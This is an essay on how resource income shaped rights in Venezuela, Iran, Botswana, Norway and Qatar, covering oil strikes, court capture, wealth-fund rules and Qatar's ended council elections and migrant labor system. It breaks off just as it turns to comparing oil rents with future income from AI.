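Venezuela was the world's largest oil exporter by the end of the 1920s, under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, who granted concessions to foreign companies. Venezuelans did not elect a president by universal suffrage until 1947. A coup removed him the next year, and elections resumed in 1958. The country then kept elected governments for four decades, although oil often supplied more than half of government revenue and, after the price rise of 1973, more than 80 percent.

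The leaders of Venezuela's main parties agreed in 1958 to respect election results and share government posts. Oil revenue made the agreement affordable by funding public jobs and subsidies and keeping taxes low. Dunning uses Venezuela as a main example of his argument that oil can make the rich more willing to accept democracy.

This arrangement came under strain when oil income fell in the 1980s. In February 1989 the government raised gasoline prices, bus fares went up, and people rioted in Caracas and other cities. The government suspended constitutional guarantees, and soldiers killed 276 people by the official count, and probably many more. Algeria's president had responded to the riots in Algiers less than five months earlier with a new constitution, but Venezuela's parties changed little. In 1998, with oil near $10 a barrel, voters elected Hugo Chávez, an officer who had led a failed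 coup in 1992.

Chávez's supporters wrote a new constitution, which about 72 percent of those voting approved in December 1999. It has 350 articles, well over a hundred of them about rights and duties, and it gives human rights treaties constitutional rank. Public and private employees may strike. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Applicable juridical rules*, Venezuela had already ratified 56 conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency, and ratified conventions are directly enforceable in the country.

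The same constitution weakened the unions it protected. According to Human Rights Watch's *Organized Labor*, the constitution put the state's electoral council in charge of union elections and limited how long union leaders could serve. A union without a certified election could not bargain. In 2004 the council ordered the largest public health workers' union to stop its election the night before the vote. The union voted anyway, and the council took 17 months to recognize the result. Meanwhile the health ministry signed a contract with a new pro-government federation that had never held an election. Chilton and Versteeg found that rights held by organizations are better protected in practice, but a government can get around this by choosing which organizations to recognize.

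### The oil strike of 2002–03

In February 2002 Chávez dismissed the president of the state oil company, PDVSA, and appointed a board close to his government. Managers called a strike in April, Chávez fired seven of them on television, and a coup removed him for two days. In December, managers and workers joined a general strike called by business and labor leaders. Output fell from about three million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. The strike cost the oil industry an estimated $20 billion, and Venezuela, a major oil exporter, had to import a tanker of gasoline from Brazil.

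The government banned the strike on December 8, and eleven days later the Supreme Court ordered the strikers back to work. PDVSA then dismissed more than 18,000 people, nearly half its workforce, and told its contractors not to hire them.

The government said the stoppage was an attempt to overthrow the president, so the law did not protect it as a strike. It had some grounds for this, because the strikers did want Chávez gone and there had been a coup eight months before. The ILO agrees that the right to strike does not cover purely political strikes, but it found that the strikers also had demands about economic policy and the running of the company, so the right applied. It added that the government could punish individuals for proven sabotage, but not thousands of people for taking part.

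Venezuelan law also gave the strikers procedural protections. An employer who wanted to dismiss people for union activity had to ask a labor inspector first, and the labor minister could suspend mass dismissals. According to Human Rights Watch, the ministry did not review the mass dismissals. By 2005 the authorities had closed 6,195 of the workers' cases. The workers had given up on 6,048 of them, and the other 147 failed or ended in a settlement that favored the company.

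These events contradict the prediction that a rentier state should respect written guarantees for oil unions better than guarantees for others. The strike cost the government so much that it made sure the same people could never strike again, so the strikers could use their leverage only once. In the example of the two rulers, Ruler B could defeat an oil strike by paying 5 for replacements. Chávez used retired staff, contractors, soldiers and employees who had stayed at work, and paid much more. Most analysts think the loss of so many engineers did lasting damage to output, although underinvestment and later American sanctions did too.

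### The Iranian oil strike of 1978–79

Iran's shah faced a similar strike and lost power. He had survived months of mass demonstrations by September 1978, when soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran and killed 79 people. American defense intelligence expected him to remain in power for another ten years. Oil workers began to strike the same month, and the monarchy fell the following February.

According to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, the oil industry directly employed roughly 81,000 people, about 2.3 percent of Iran's 3.54 million workers. The first strikes ended when officials made concessions. By the time the strikes resumed in December, blue-collar and office workers had elected committees, and they wanted the shah to leave. Soldiers forced some men to work at bayonet point, but they went on strike too. When officials threatened to dismiss the strikers, more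 than 6,000 resigned. In early January 1979 production was about 250,000 barrels a day, around a twentieth of the normal level and a quarter of what Iran itself needed in winter. The army and the ministries ran short of fuel.

The strike bears on a wider argument about oil and democracy. Timothy Mitchell proposed in *Carbon Democracy* that coal helped workers win the vote because they could stop it at mines, railways and docks. Oil needs fewer workers, who work above ground under supervision, and it flows through pipelines and in tankers that can change course. But *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) argues from the Iranian case that the physical nature of oil did not prevent workers from organizing on a huge scale. Their political ideas and organizations also mattered.

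In Iran, office staff and refinery hands struck together, as did much of the rest of the country, and the shah had lost confidence in his allies. In Venezuela, managers led the strike alongside business owners, but many poor people supported the president, and enough employees kept working that he could restart the fields. An oil strike gives workers a chance to bring down a government, but they are unlikely to do it alone.

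The Iranian workers did not win the rights they had asked for, either. In October 1978 they had demanded an end to martial law, freedom for political prisoners and the abolition of the secret police, all of which would have helped people outside the industry. On December 29 Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution, created a committee to oversee the strikes. It persuaded workers to produce enough fuel for the public, and by late January it was issuing export permits. According to Jafari's *centrality of class independence*, this control over oil gave Khomeini's revolutionary council the authority to act as a rival government.

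Local strike committees had no national organization that could have bargained with Khomeini. In Ahwaz, Marxists had held 35 percent of the seats on the strike committee, but after the revolution Khomeini's supporters and their allies organized new elections that cut this to 15 percent. The constitution of December 1979 allowed parties and provided for workers' councils, but the new government soon dissolved the councils that workers had formed themselves. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari 2018) recounts that by late 1981 Khomeini's forces held all state power and had repressed their rivals. The new rulers collected the oil income and needed the population's taxes as little as the shah had.

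### How Venezuela lost its courts

In August 2002 Venezuela's Supreme Court could still defy Chávez, voting 11 to 8 to drop charges against four officers accused over the coup against him. In 2004, as oil prices rose, his majority in parliament passed a law that enlarged the court from 20 judges to 32 and made judges easier to remove. It then filled the new seats with supporters. Antonio Canova and colleagues, Venezuelan lawyers who examined more than 45,000 of the court's rulings issued up to 2013, reported that the government had not lost a case.

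Lower courts sometimes ruled against the government, but with little effect. In 2005 a judge stopped the labor inspectorate from negotiating with a new pro-government union at the Caracas airport until it found out which union had more members. The inspectorate replied, falsely, that the older union had not held a valid election, and the judge lifted the order. A court corrected the mistake in August 2006, but the inspectorate and the new union had already signed their agreement.

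Venezuela's oil income then collapsed as the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. The opposition won parliament in December 2015. Rights did not improve, contrary to what one would expect if rulers bargain when they need money. The outgoing parliament rushed through the appointment of new judges, and the court blocked the work of the incoming parliament. In 2017 President Nicolás Maduro created a constituent assembly that never wrote a constitution but took powers that allowed it to replace the legislature, according to la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026). The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner of the 2024 election without publishing the tally sheets, and the court confirmed the result.

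Maduro's response differed from Algeria's response to falling rents in 1988–89 partly because he had more to lose by leaving office. A government that expects to be prosecuted if it loses an election has a reason to cancel it that has little to do with oil. Maduro also had courts that would approve what he did, which Chávez had secured during the boom.

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Maduro in Caracas and took him away, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president with President Trump's approval. In September, UN experts found that the worst abuses had declined. ABC Color's *Misión ONU alerta que aparato represivo en Venezuela sigue intacto* (2026) reports that they found fewer long detentions and disappearances, and that hundreds of political prisoners had been released. But the experts had received information on 64 new cases of torture since January, and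 between 300 and 500 people remained in prison for political reasons. The laws that officials had used against dissidents were still in force, and at least 19 officials the experts had held responsible for grave abuses still held key posts.

Venezuela still had no election date on December 3, 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026). Washington wants the country to renew the Supreme Court by the end of the year and then the electoral council. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. In October she promised to hold every election the constitution requires but said a series of objectives mattered more than a calendar date, according to MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026).

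Venezuela's supreme court is to have 32 judges again, after a cut to 20 in 2022. The nominations committee received 1,066 applications for the seats (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Drops 20% of Court Applicants*, 2026), and 12 of its 23 members represent civil society. But parliament makes the final choice, and Maduro's movement still controls parliament (Caraota Digital, *Concluye el proceso de postulaciones para renovar el Tribunal Supremo de Justicia*). Sixteen of the 20 sitting judges have applied to stay (Montero, *80% de los jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo*).

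Rodríguez depends more on the United States than on Venezuelan taxpayers, much as Kuwait's exiled rulers did in 1990. The United States also has an oil agreement with her government. Venezuelans' chances of recovering their rights therefore depend partly on whether Washington cares more about the elections or the oil.

### Botswana: diamonds under an elected government

Botswana became independent from Britain in 1966 with a bill of rights and an elected parliament. Prospectors found diamonds at Orapa in 1967, and that year the government passed a law that moved mineral rights from the tribes to the state. The mine opened in 1971. President Seretse Khama was born heir to the chieftaincy whose land held the diamonds, so his own people gave up the most.

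By the late 1980s minerals supplied about half of Botswana's government revenue, a larger share than oil has usually supplied in Norway. Botswana is therefore a much better test of the rentier theory than Norway, and it held regular elections throughout. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2003 that the explanation lies in the country's earlier history. Tswana chiefs had long had to debate decisions in public assemblies, British rule disturbed these customs little, and the cattle owners who led the country after independence wanted secure property for themselves. In their account, the written constitution set limits that people were already used to.

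Skeptics can point out that the same party won every election in Botswana for 58 years, so its leaders rarely had to give anything up to respect rights. In 2005 President Festus Mogae deported Kenneth Good, an Australian political scientist who had criticized the government, and the country's highest court ruled that it could not question the decision. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found in Good's favor in 2010, but the government refused to comply.

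The best test of the skeptics' argument came when Botswana's diamond income fell. Demand for natural diamonds slumped in 2023 and 2024, partly because laboratories can now grow cheap substitutes, and the economy shrank. In October 2024 voters removed the ruling party, and President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete and handed over power within days. Political rights survived the slump better than public services did. In August 2025 the new president, Duma Boko, declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicines. In the Gulf the pattern is reversed, with governments protecting benefits and restricting political rights.

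### The San and the 2006 ruling

The San, whose ancestors lived by hunting and gathering in southern Africa long before the Tswana majority arrived, had fewer protections. In 1961 the British administration created the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, partly so that the San living there could continue their way of life. The government moved most of them out in 1997 and 2002. In early 2002 it stopped their food rations, sealed their main water borehole and refused them hunting licenses. It said it wanted to protect wildlife and could provide schools and clinics more easily elsewhere. Campaigners said the government wanted the diamonds under the reserve, which it denied. A company opened a diamond mine there in 2014 and closed it three years later.

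More than 200 San sued. The constitution had a clause allowing restrictions on other people's entry to certain areas to protect "Bushmen", as the San were then called. Parliament deleted the clause in 2005, while the case was in court. Even so, on December 13, 2006, the High Court ruled by two to one that the San had lawfully occupied their land, that the government had taken it without their consent, and that refusing them hunting licenses was unlawful. But a different majority ruled that the government could lawfully end services in the reserve.

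The government then carried out the ruling as narrowly as it could. It let only the people named in the case and their children return without permits, and it kept the borehole closed. The San went back to court and lost in 2010, then won on appeal in January 2011, when the judges called their treatment degrading and allowed them to use the borehole at their own expense. Another family spent nearly three years trying to bury an elderly man, Pitseng Gaoberekwe, on his ancestral land in the reserve. The Court of Appeal ruled against them. The government of Boko, who had represented the San as a lawyer, allowed the burial in December 2024, weeks after taking office.

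The San were few, paid little tax and did no work that the diamond industry needed, so they could not put pressure on the government by withholding taxes or labor. The written guarantee still helped them, because Botswana's courts were independent and foreign supporters helped with the cost of a long case. They won a judgment that they could use again in 2011. But the government issued the permits and ran the water supply, and the San were allowed one burial only after a change of government.

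### Norway: oil that does not replace taxes

Norway adopted its constitution in 1814, made governments answer to parliament in 1884 and gave all adult men and women the vote by 1913. Oil production began in 1971. The state takes most of the rent through a combined tax rate of 78 percent on oil company profits and direct ownership of many fields.

Norway puts all of the state's net petroleum income into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests abroad. Parliament set it up by law in 1990, and the first deposit came in 1996. Money leaves the fund only as a transfer to the budget that parliament has approved. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should, over time, spend only the fund's expected real return. The government estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. The fund was worth about 20 trillion kroner (some $2 trillion) in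 2025, so 3 percent was about 600 billion kroner.

Norway's rule separates the government's oil income from what it can spend. Suppose the fund holds 1,000 and oil brings in 50 in an ordinary year or 150 in a boom. Without the rule, the government could spend another 100 in the boom. With the rule, the fund ends the year at 1,050 or 1,150, and the government can spend 3 percent of that, which is 31.5 or 34.5. The boom adds only 3 to the next budget, and the other 97 stays invested. A minister who wants more has to raise taxes or cut something else, so Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25 percent VAT. Fund transfers cover roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget.

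Norway, the usual counterexample to the resource curse, is therefore weak evidence about rulers who no longer need taxes. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's formula, resource income (*R*) rose but the tax rate (*t*) hardly fell. Norway shows that voters who already control the treasury can choose to keep taxing themselves. They did so while they were prosperous, and while every party expected to lose an election some day and so had reason to worry about how its opponents would use the money.

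Norway also restricts oil strikes. Its governments have repeatedly ended them by sending the dispute to compulsory arbitration, most recently in July 2022, when a strike threatened gas exports to Europe. The ILO has criticized this practice. Unlike Venezuela's strikers, Norway's went back to their jobs and their unions.

Court victories do not always bring quick results either. In October 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that two wind farms at Fosen violated the rights of Sami reindeer herders, an indigenous minority specifically protected by the constitution. The turbines were still running 500 days later, when young protesters blocked the entrances to several ministries. The herders reached settlements with the companies in 2023 and 2024. This case involved wind power, not oil, but the herders, like the San, won in court and then had to wait because the government was slow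 to act.

### Clauses that govern the money

Many constitutions say who owns the oil or what it should pay for. Algeria's 1989 text made the subsoil and energy sources the property of the "national community", and Iraq's 2005 constitution states that oil and gas belong to all the people. International IDEA's *Oil and Natural Gas* (2014) describes a consensus that such clauses in the Arab region have done "very little if anything" to make the industry transparent and have failed to ensure a fair distribution of revenue. Ownership clauses are especially weak because they rarely give individuals a claim. An individual Iraqi, for example, cannot sell a share of an oilfield, collect income from it or sue over it.

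Venezuela's 1999 constitution went further. Article 311 says that income from the subsoil should tend to finance productive investment, education and health, and Article 321 requires a fund to stabilize public spending when revenue swings. A stabilization fund already existed and held about $7 billion in 2001, but the government had spent nearly all of it by the end of 2003. From 2005 Chávez directed tens of billions of dollars into a development fund that he controlled, outside the normal budget. Article 321 set no minimum balance for the stabilization fund, and the government controlled the only court that could have enforced the article.

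Ordinary laws have failed in the same way. To get World Bank support for an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved most of the revenue for schools, health, roads and similar purposes, and a tenth for future generations. In early 2006, with oil flowing and rebels advancing, the government abolished the future generations' share and added security to the list of priorities. Chad no longer needed the bank once the pipeline was built. Algeria created an oil savings fund in 2000 and emptied it by 2017 through its annual budgets, without breaking any rule.

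In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The amendment lets the state use the principal only for income-producing investments, and no legislature has spent it. But the amendment does not protect the fund's yearly dividend to residents, which people had come to regard as a right. After the governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that it depends on the legislature's yearly budget.

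Since the 1990s, Botswana has relied on a budget guideline that divides everyday spending by non-mineral revenue. Everyday spending excludes education and health, which count as investment. If non-mineral revenue is 60 and everyday spending is 55, the ratio is 0.92 and diamond revenue funds only investment. If everyday spending rises to 66, the ratio is 1.1 and diamond revenue also funds some running costs. The ratio exceeded 1 in several years and no one was penalized, although the government did save for decades, partly in a wealth fund called the Pula Fund.

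Norway's constitution contains no such clause, and its spending guideline isn't a law, so parliament could drop it at any time. The guideline has lasted because opposition parties, statisticians and newspapers can see each year how much the government takes and have reasons to complain. A similar fund would make an autocrat even less dependent on his people than oil wells do, because oil workers can stop production but not dividends from foreign shares. Kuwait's government lived on such income in exile. Anyone who proposes a wealth fund to share the income from AI has to settle who controls withdrawals before deciding how large the fund should be.

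### What four chosen cases can prove

The four countries are well known because of how they turned out, so they can't show how often oil destroys rights or how often earlier institutions prevent it. They also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of whether institutions or resource income came first. Norway was already far richer than the others when its oil arrived, and it has peaceful neighbors. Botswana had about 600,000 people at independence, most of them from closely related groups. Algeria had just fought an eight-year war that left its army the strongest institution in the country.

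These cases can disprove claims about what always happens in resource states. Venezuela built an elected government on rents before 1999, and its government became more repressive when the rents ran out after 2014. In Botswana, which has relied heavily on diamonds for decades, the ruling party lost an election and left office.

Rights lasted in Botswana and Norway, where they came before the resource money, but Venezuela is hard to reconcile with a general rule. The country had held competitive elections for 45 years when its largest boom began in 2003, compared with Botswana's five or six when the Orapa mine opened, yet its courts lost their independence within two years. Venezuelan democracy had itself developed on oil income and was already failing in the 1990s. If that explains the difference, the age of the institutions matters less than the source of their funding.

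These histories also allow a country to be compared with itself over time, as in the fixed-effects studies. Algeria changed its term limit three times in twenty years, twice in the direction one would expect from the oil price. This isn't strong evidence, since Bouteflika wanted a third term in 2008 and would have wanted one whatever the oil price. Botswana's 2024 election is more informative because the government had strong reasons to hold on to power and rents had just shrunk. If diamond income doesn't recover, Botswana will have to tax its citizens more heavily than it ever has, and researchers will be able to see whether people who already have the vote ask for anything further in return.

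## Qatar: citizens the economy does not need, and workers without citizenship

Qatar has about 3.2 million residents. About 90 percent of them are noncitizens, according to Davis in *Iran war cripples Qatar's gas-powered economy as Hormuz crisis deepens*. The citizens do little of the work that earns the state's income and pay no personal income tax, yet they receive secure jobs, land and free services. The foreigners do nearly all the work and have few rights. If rulers gave rights to the people whose labor they needed most, the positions would be reversed. The two groups live under the same emir and constitution, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that make whole countries hard to compare.

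### Who does the work

Qatar's National Planning Council surveyed about 65,000 people for its 2024 workforce estimates. The Gulf Research Center's *Qatar* gives the breakdown by industry, and a companion page gives it by type of employer.

| Workers in 2024 | Qataris | Non-Qataris |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 127,477 | 2,113,029 |
| Government departments | 88,722 | 77,291 |
| Private companies | 10,223 | 1,765,650 |
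| Construction | 1,582 | 701,356 |
| Mining and quarrying, including oil and gas | 7,234 | 28,446 |
| Domestic work | 0 | 169,205 |

Foreigners make up 94 percent of Qatar's workforce. Seven in ten working Qataris work in government departments, and only 8 percent work for private companies. If every Qatari stopped working, construction would lose 0.2 percent of its workers and oil and gas about a fifth, but government departments would lose more than half. The emir therefore needs some citizens, mostly as officials, police and soldiers.

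Writers on Qatar often say that oil and gas employ about 2 percent of its workers. Cullen Hendrix of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, used the figure in a *Foreign Policy* essay comparing a future AI economy to an oil state. According to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, he wrote that the industry accounts for about 40 percent of GDP, 80 percent of government revenue and 2 percent of employment, and that foreigners hold most of the jobs.

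The official survey supports his claim about jobs. Mining and quarrying employed 35,680 people, 80 percent of them foreigners, and made up 1.6 percent of all workers. That category includes stone quarries but excludes refineries and petrochemical plants, which count as manufacturing, so 2 percent is a reasonable estimate for the oil and gas industry. Beblawi gave nearly the same share for the Arab oil states of the 1980s.

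Hendrix's other figures depend more on definitions. Davis reports that gas and related exports supply more than 60 percent of state revenue, which is compatible with 80 percent for oil and gas together. In Arab News' *Qatar’s non-hydrocarbon GDP share rises to about 70%* (2026), the central bank's governor put non-hydrocarbon sectors at nearly 70 percent of GDP, which leaves about 30 percent for oil and gas. On either account, fewer than 2 percent of workers produce about a third of the country's output.

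### The promise of an elected council

In April 2003, 96.6 percent of voters approved a permanent constitution, according to the Government Communications Office's *State of Qatar*. Article 77 of the constitution, which came into force in 2005, set up a Shura Council, or consultative council, of 45 members. Citizens were to elect 30 by direct secret ballot, and the emir would appoint the other 15.

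The first election took place sixteen years later. Until then, the old appointed council kept meeting. Emir Hamad bin Khalifa announced an election for 2013, but it never happened, and his son Tamim called one for October 2, 2021. In a speech quoted in Gulf News' *Qatar referendum to vote on scrapping Shura Council elections*, Tamim later said that he had refused to leave parts of the constitution unimplemented, although some loyal citizens had reservations.

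The election law divided citizens by ancestry. Qatar counts people as "original" citizens if their families settled there before 1930, and as naturalized if their families acquired citizenship later. Naturalized citizens could not stand for the council, and could vote only if they were born in Qatar and had a Qatari grandfather. Many members of the Al Murrah, a large tribe with ties to Saudi Arabia, faced these restrictions. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* explains that their loyalty had already become a sensitive subject in 2017, when Saudi Arabia and its allies began a blockade of Qatar.

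Members of the tribe protested in August 2021, and the authorities arrested some critics. In May 2022 a court sentenced two lawyers who had opposed the law to life in prison, according to Amnesty International. The vote went ahead, but 101 of the 233 candidates withdrew on election day, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Protect citizens’ political rights and restore election of Shura Council members*. None of the 28 women who ran won a seat. Two of the fifteen members the emir then appointed were women.

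Three years later the emir proposed to end the elections. He told the council on October 15, 2024 that competing in elections could set families and tribes against one another. Two weeks later all 45 members, including the elected ones, approved his amendments. Citizens voted on them in a referendum on November 5. The government announced a turnout of 84 percent, with 90.6 percent in favor.

The emir now appoints all 49 members of the council by decree, according to Qatar News Agency's *Shura Council* (2025). This ended the inequality over council elections, because no citizen votes for the council anymore. The amendments also dropped the rule that ministers and council members must be original citizens, so naturalized Qataris can hold these posts if the emir appoints them.

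### Was the change constitutional?

Article 146 of Qatar's constitution allows changes to rights and public liberties only to give citizens more of them. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens’ right to political participation* (2024) argues that abolishing the elected seats plainly broke this rule.

The government could reply that the amendments did not change the right to elect and be elected. That right is in Article 42, in the part of the constitution on rights, whereas Article 77 is in the part on the powers of state institutions. Qataris can also still vote for a municipal council, as they have since 1999, so Article 42 retains some effect.

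The explanatory memorandum makes this reply hard to accept. The drafting committee wrote it, and the emir at the time issued it in 2005 as the reference for interpreting the constitution. It lists the right to vote among the rights that Article 146 protects, warns against diminishing rights on the pretext of organizing them, and describes the council as representing the people. *The Permanent Constitution of the State of Qatar* (2024), from the Government Communications Office, still prints the memorandum after the amended text, including its account of thirty elected members, although the council no longer has elected members.

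Qatar has no obvious forum for this dispute. Article 140 provides for a judicial body to review laws and regulations but does not mention constitutional amendments. The right to vote therefore remains in Qatar's constitution, as press freedom does in Kuwait's.

The loss was real but limited, and much smaller than in Kuwait, where parliament had far more power. Qatar's elected council could approve the budget, question ministers and remove a minister by a two-thirds vote. It could not remove the prime minister or oversee the bodies that advise the emir directly, which, according to the memorandum, include the one responsible for investing state reserves. ABC News' *Qatar's ruler says his nation will vote on abandoning legislative elections* describes the council as an advisory body without influence over defense, security or the economy.

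### What citizens kept

Qataris kept their material benefits when the government ended the elections that the constitution had guaranteed. These benefits include free schooling, health care, water, and electricity, as well as land, cheap loans for building a house, and a good chance of a government job. The constitution requires little of this. It gives citizens a right to education and makes the state responsible for public health, but it contains no right to a house or a government job.

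The benefits could outlast the vote because they never depended on it. Qataris had them before 2021, when the council was unelected, and even an elected council could not have defended the benefits against the emir. This case shows that a ruler with gas income may keep supporting people who have no vote, but not that he always will. Only two years have passed since the vote ended.

In 2026 Iran's attacks damaged the gas plants at Ras Laffan, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped almost all gas exports for more than two months. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the emir told the council in October that state revenue had fallen by 42 percent in the first half of the year and spending by 14 percent, without harm to essential services. If the budget had been balanced before, the deficit would equal 28 percent of earlier spending. Qatar can cover such a deficit for years from its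 sovereign wealth fund, which Davis values at $600 billion, or nearly $1.9 million per citizen if there are about 320,000 citizens.

When energy prices fell after 2014, the state oil company dismissed about a thousand people, mostly foreigners. The government would like citizens to depend on it less. The Government Communications Office's *Ministry of Labour unveils National Strategy for Effective Workforce 2024-2030* sets a target to raise the share of Qatari workers in private and joint companies from 17 to 20 percent by 2030. Meeting that modest target would require moving 16,000 people into the private sector.

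### Late rentierism

In *A Theory of "Late Rentierism" in the Arab States of the Gulf* (2011), the political scientist Matthew Gray argued that rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes keep trying to please them because globalization, new media and a young population looking for work had made it impossible for a state to hand out money and otherwise ignore society. He thought the older rentier theory described the 1970s better than the present. In his account, the Gulf states still lived on rents and remained undemocratic, but they had become responsive to society.

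He meant that rulers follow public opinion, adjust unpopular policies and look for legitimacy beyond handouts. They also plan for the long term, run state companies as businesses, open their economies selectively and use an active foreign policy to gain prestige and protection. Qatar fits this description closely, with its airline, its television network Al Jazeera and its mediation between warring parties.

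Several decisions in Qatar look like attempts to keep citizens content before they complain. In September 2011, after uprisings had brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, the government raised the basic pay of Qatari civil servants by 60 percent, although Qatar had seen hardly any unrest. In 2024 the emir also held a referendum on amending the constitution, although Article 144 requires only his approval and a two-thirds vote of the council. Voters, who had seen critics of the last election law go to prison, approved the changes within three weeks of his announcing the idea.

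Money alone may not be enough to satisfy citizens. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2019), Jocelyn Sage Mitchell and Justin Gengler found in survey data that Qataris who thought the state distributed its wealth unfairly were less satisfied with their own finances, even when they were well off. This finding may help explain why the emir treated the quarrel between original and naturalized citizens as a danger. He could have settled it just as equally, and in line with Article 146, by giving every citizen the vote.

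Gray's idea of late rentierism is easy to illustrate but hard to test, because almost any decision fits it. A ruler who gives way counts as responsive, and one who refuses counts as undemocratic. The idea does usefully distinguish influence from rights. Qataris have influence because the emir wants their approval, and they can lose it whenever he decides that someone else's approval matters more or that a particular group's approval doesn't matter.

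### Kafala

The Gulf's *kafala*, or sponsorship, system ties a foreign worker's legal residence to one employer. Before Qatar's reforms, the employer brought the worker in and had to renew the residence permit. The worker needed the employer's written consent, called a no-objection certificate, to change jobs, and an exit permit to leave the country. An employer could make a worker's residence illegal by letting the permit lapse, or get the worker arrested and deported by reporting them for "absconding".

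This gives employers power over pay as well as movement. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), by Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, examines a 2011 reform in the United Arab Emirates that let migrants change employers when their contracts ended. The earnings of workers already in the country rose by about 10 percent. Employers had been able to pay them less because they couldn't leave for a rival. The reform also reduced hiring of new migrants and lowered their pay, so people still abroad may have been worse off.

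Qatar's constitution gives foreigners some protection. Article 35 makes all persons equal before the law, Article 36 bans torture, and Article 52 protects the person and property of every legal resident. But only citizens have the rights to assemble and to form associations, and according to the memorandum, the right of association in Article 45 doesn't cover trade unions. Under the 2004 labor law, only Qataris may join workers' committees. So migrants, whose strikes could stop the economy, have no right to organize, while the few Qataris in private companies have a limited one.

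### Reform under scrutiny

Pressure for change came mostly from abroad. After FIFA, football's governing body, awarded Qatar the 2022 World Cup in December 2010, journalists and campaigners began to report on the labor camps. In June 2014, workers' delegates to the ILO's annual conference filed a complaint against Qatar over forced labor. The complaint could have led to a commission of inquiry, the ILO's most serious investigation. The ILO closed the case in November 2017, after Qatar had agreed to a three-year program of reform and an ILO office in Doha. By then the Saudi-led blockade had been under way for five months, which gave Qatar another reason to seek international support.

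The main changes followed quickly:

- In 2017, a law on domestic workers limited their working day to ten hours and gave them a weekly day off. Another set up committees to settle labor disputes within weeks.
- In 2018, most workers no longer needed an exit permit. The government extended this to domestic workers in 2020.
- In August 2020, the government abolished the no-objection certificate and announced a minimum wage for every nationality. Since March 2021 it has been 1,000 riyals a month (about $275), plus allowances if the employer doesn't provide food and housing.

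The ILO reported in November 2022 that the minimum wage had raised the basic pay of 280,000 people, about 13 percent of the workforce. The authorities had also approved more than 300,000 job changes. Companies could set up joint committees with elected worker representatives, but these covered only about 40,000 workers, roughly 2 percent of the migrants. Workers filed more than 34,000 complaints in a year, over twice as many as before. The ILO linked the increase to a new online system, but part of the increase may be because more people thought complaining was worthwhile.

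Some citizens objected, and in February 2021 the Shura Council, whose members the emir still appointed, recommended limits on how often workers could change jobs and how many could leave one company in a year. Many Qatari families and businesses sponsor migrant workers and lose cheap labor when those workers gain the right to change jobs. The government did not make these limits law, but workers later reported that officials wanted a resignation letter stamped by the employer, which nearly restored the old certificate. A ruler who listens to his citizens, as Gray describes, may therefore have a reason to do less for migrants.

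### After the World Cup

Much of the foreign attention ended with the World Cup in December 2022. If that attention had produced the reforms, one would expect them to weaken afterwards. Qatar kept the laws and the ILO kept its office, but enforcement is the weak point. Amnesty International, in *A Legacy in Jeopardy* (2023), found that employers were still withholding wages and that many workers still faced obstacles when changing jobs. Domestic workers, who live in their employers' homes, were still among the worst protected.

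The number of work-related deaths is the least settled matter. *The Guardian* counted more than 6,500 deaths between 2010 and 2020 among migrants from five South Asian countries, from all causes and in all jobs. The ILO counted 50 deaths from work accidents in 2020 alone. The figures differ partly because doctors recorded many deaths of young men as natural or as cardiac arrest without finding the underlying cause. Families can't claim compensation for a death that the authorities don't class as work-related, so the failure to investigate also deprives them of a legal right.

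In November 2024 FIFA published a study commissioned by its human rights subcommittee. The study concluded that FIFA shared responsibility for providing a remedy to workers harmed in connection with the 2022 World Cup. FIFA instead put its $50 million legacy fund into international programs on health, refugees and other matters.

### Needed together, replaceable one at a time

Qatar could not function without its migrants, but an employer can replace almost any one of them. If one of the 701,356 foreign construction workers stops work, his company can have him deported and recruit another from Nepal or Bangladesh. No recruiter could replace them all at once, but the bans on unions and the threat of deportation prevent them from acting together. Chilton and Versteeg's finding that organizations protect rights better than individuals do helps explain why rulers might give migrants a minimum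 wage and still refuse them a union.

In August 2022, three months before the World Cup, at least 60 workers blocked a road in Doha outside the offices of a company that had not paid some of them for months. The police detained a number of them, and the authorities deported some. The labor ministry then said it would pay the wages. The protest got results on pay, at least for those who stayed, but others lost the right to live in the country.

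Article 38 forbids the state to banish a citizen, which may be the most valuable right that Qataris have and migrants lack. But under Article 41, the nationality law determines who is a citizen. Starting in the late 1990s, Qatar revoked the nationality of thousands of people in the Ghufran, a clan of the Al Murrah tribe, after some members took part in an attempted coup. It later restored citizenship to most of them, but Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that some families were still stateless, without the right to work, own property or use free public services. Kuwait has withdrawn citizenship from far more people since 2024.

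## How far the comparison carries over to income from AI

If machines could do the jobs of Qatar's foreign workers, the emir would no longer need them even as a group. Several writers on AI expect something similar to happen to most people in most countries, and they cite oil states as evidence of what would follow.

### The argument from oil to AI

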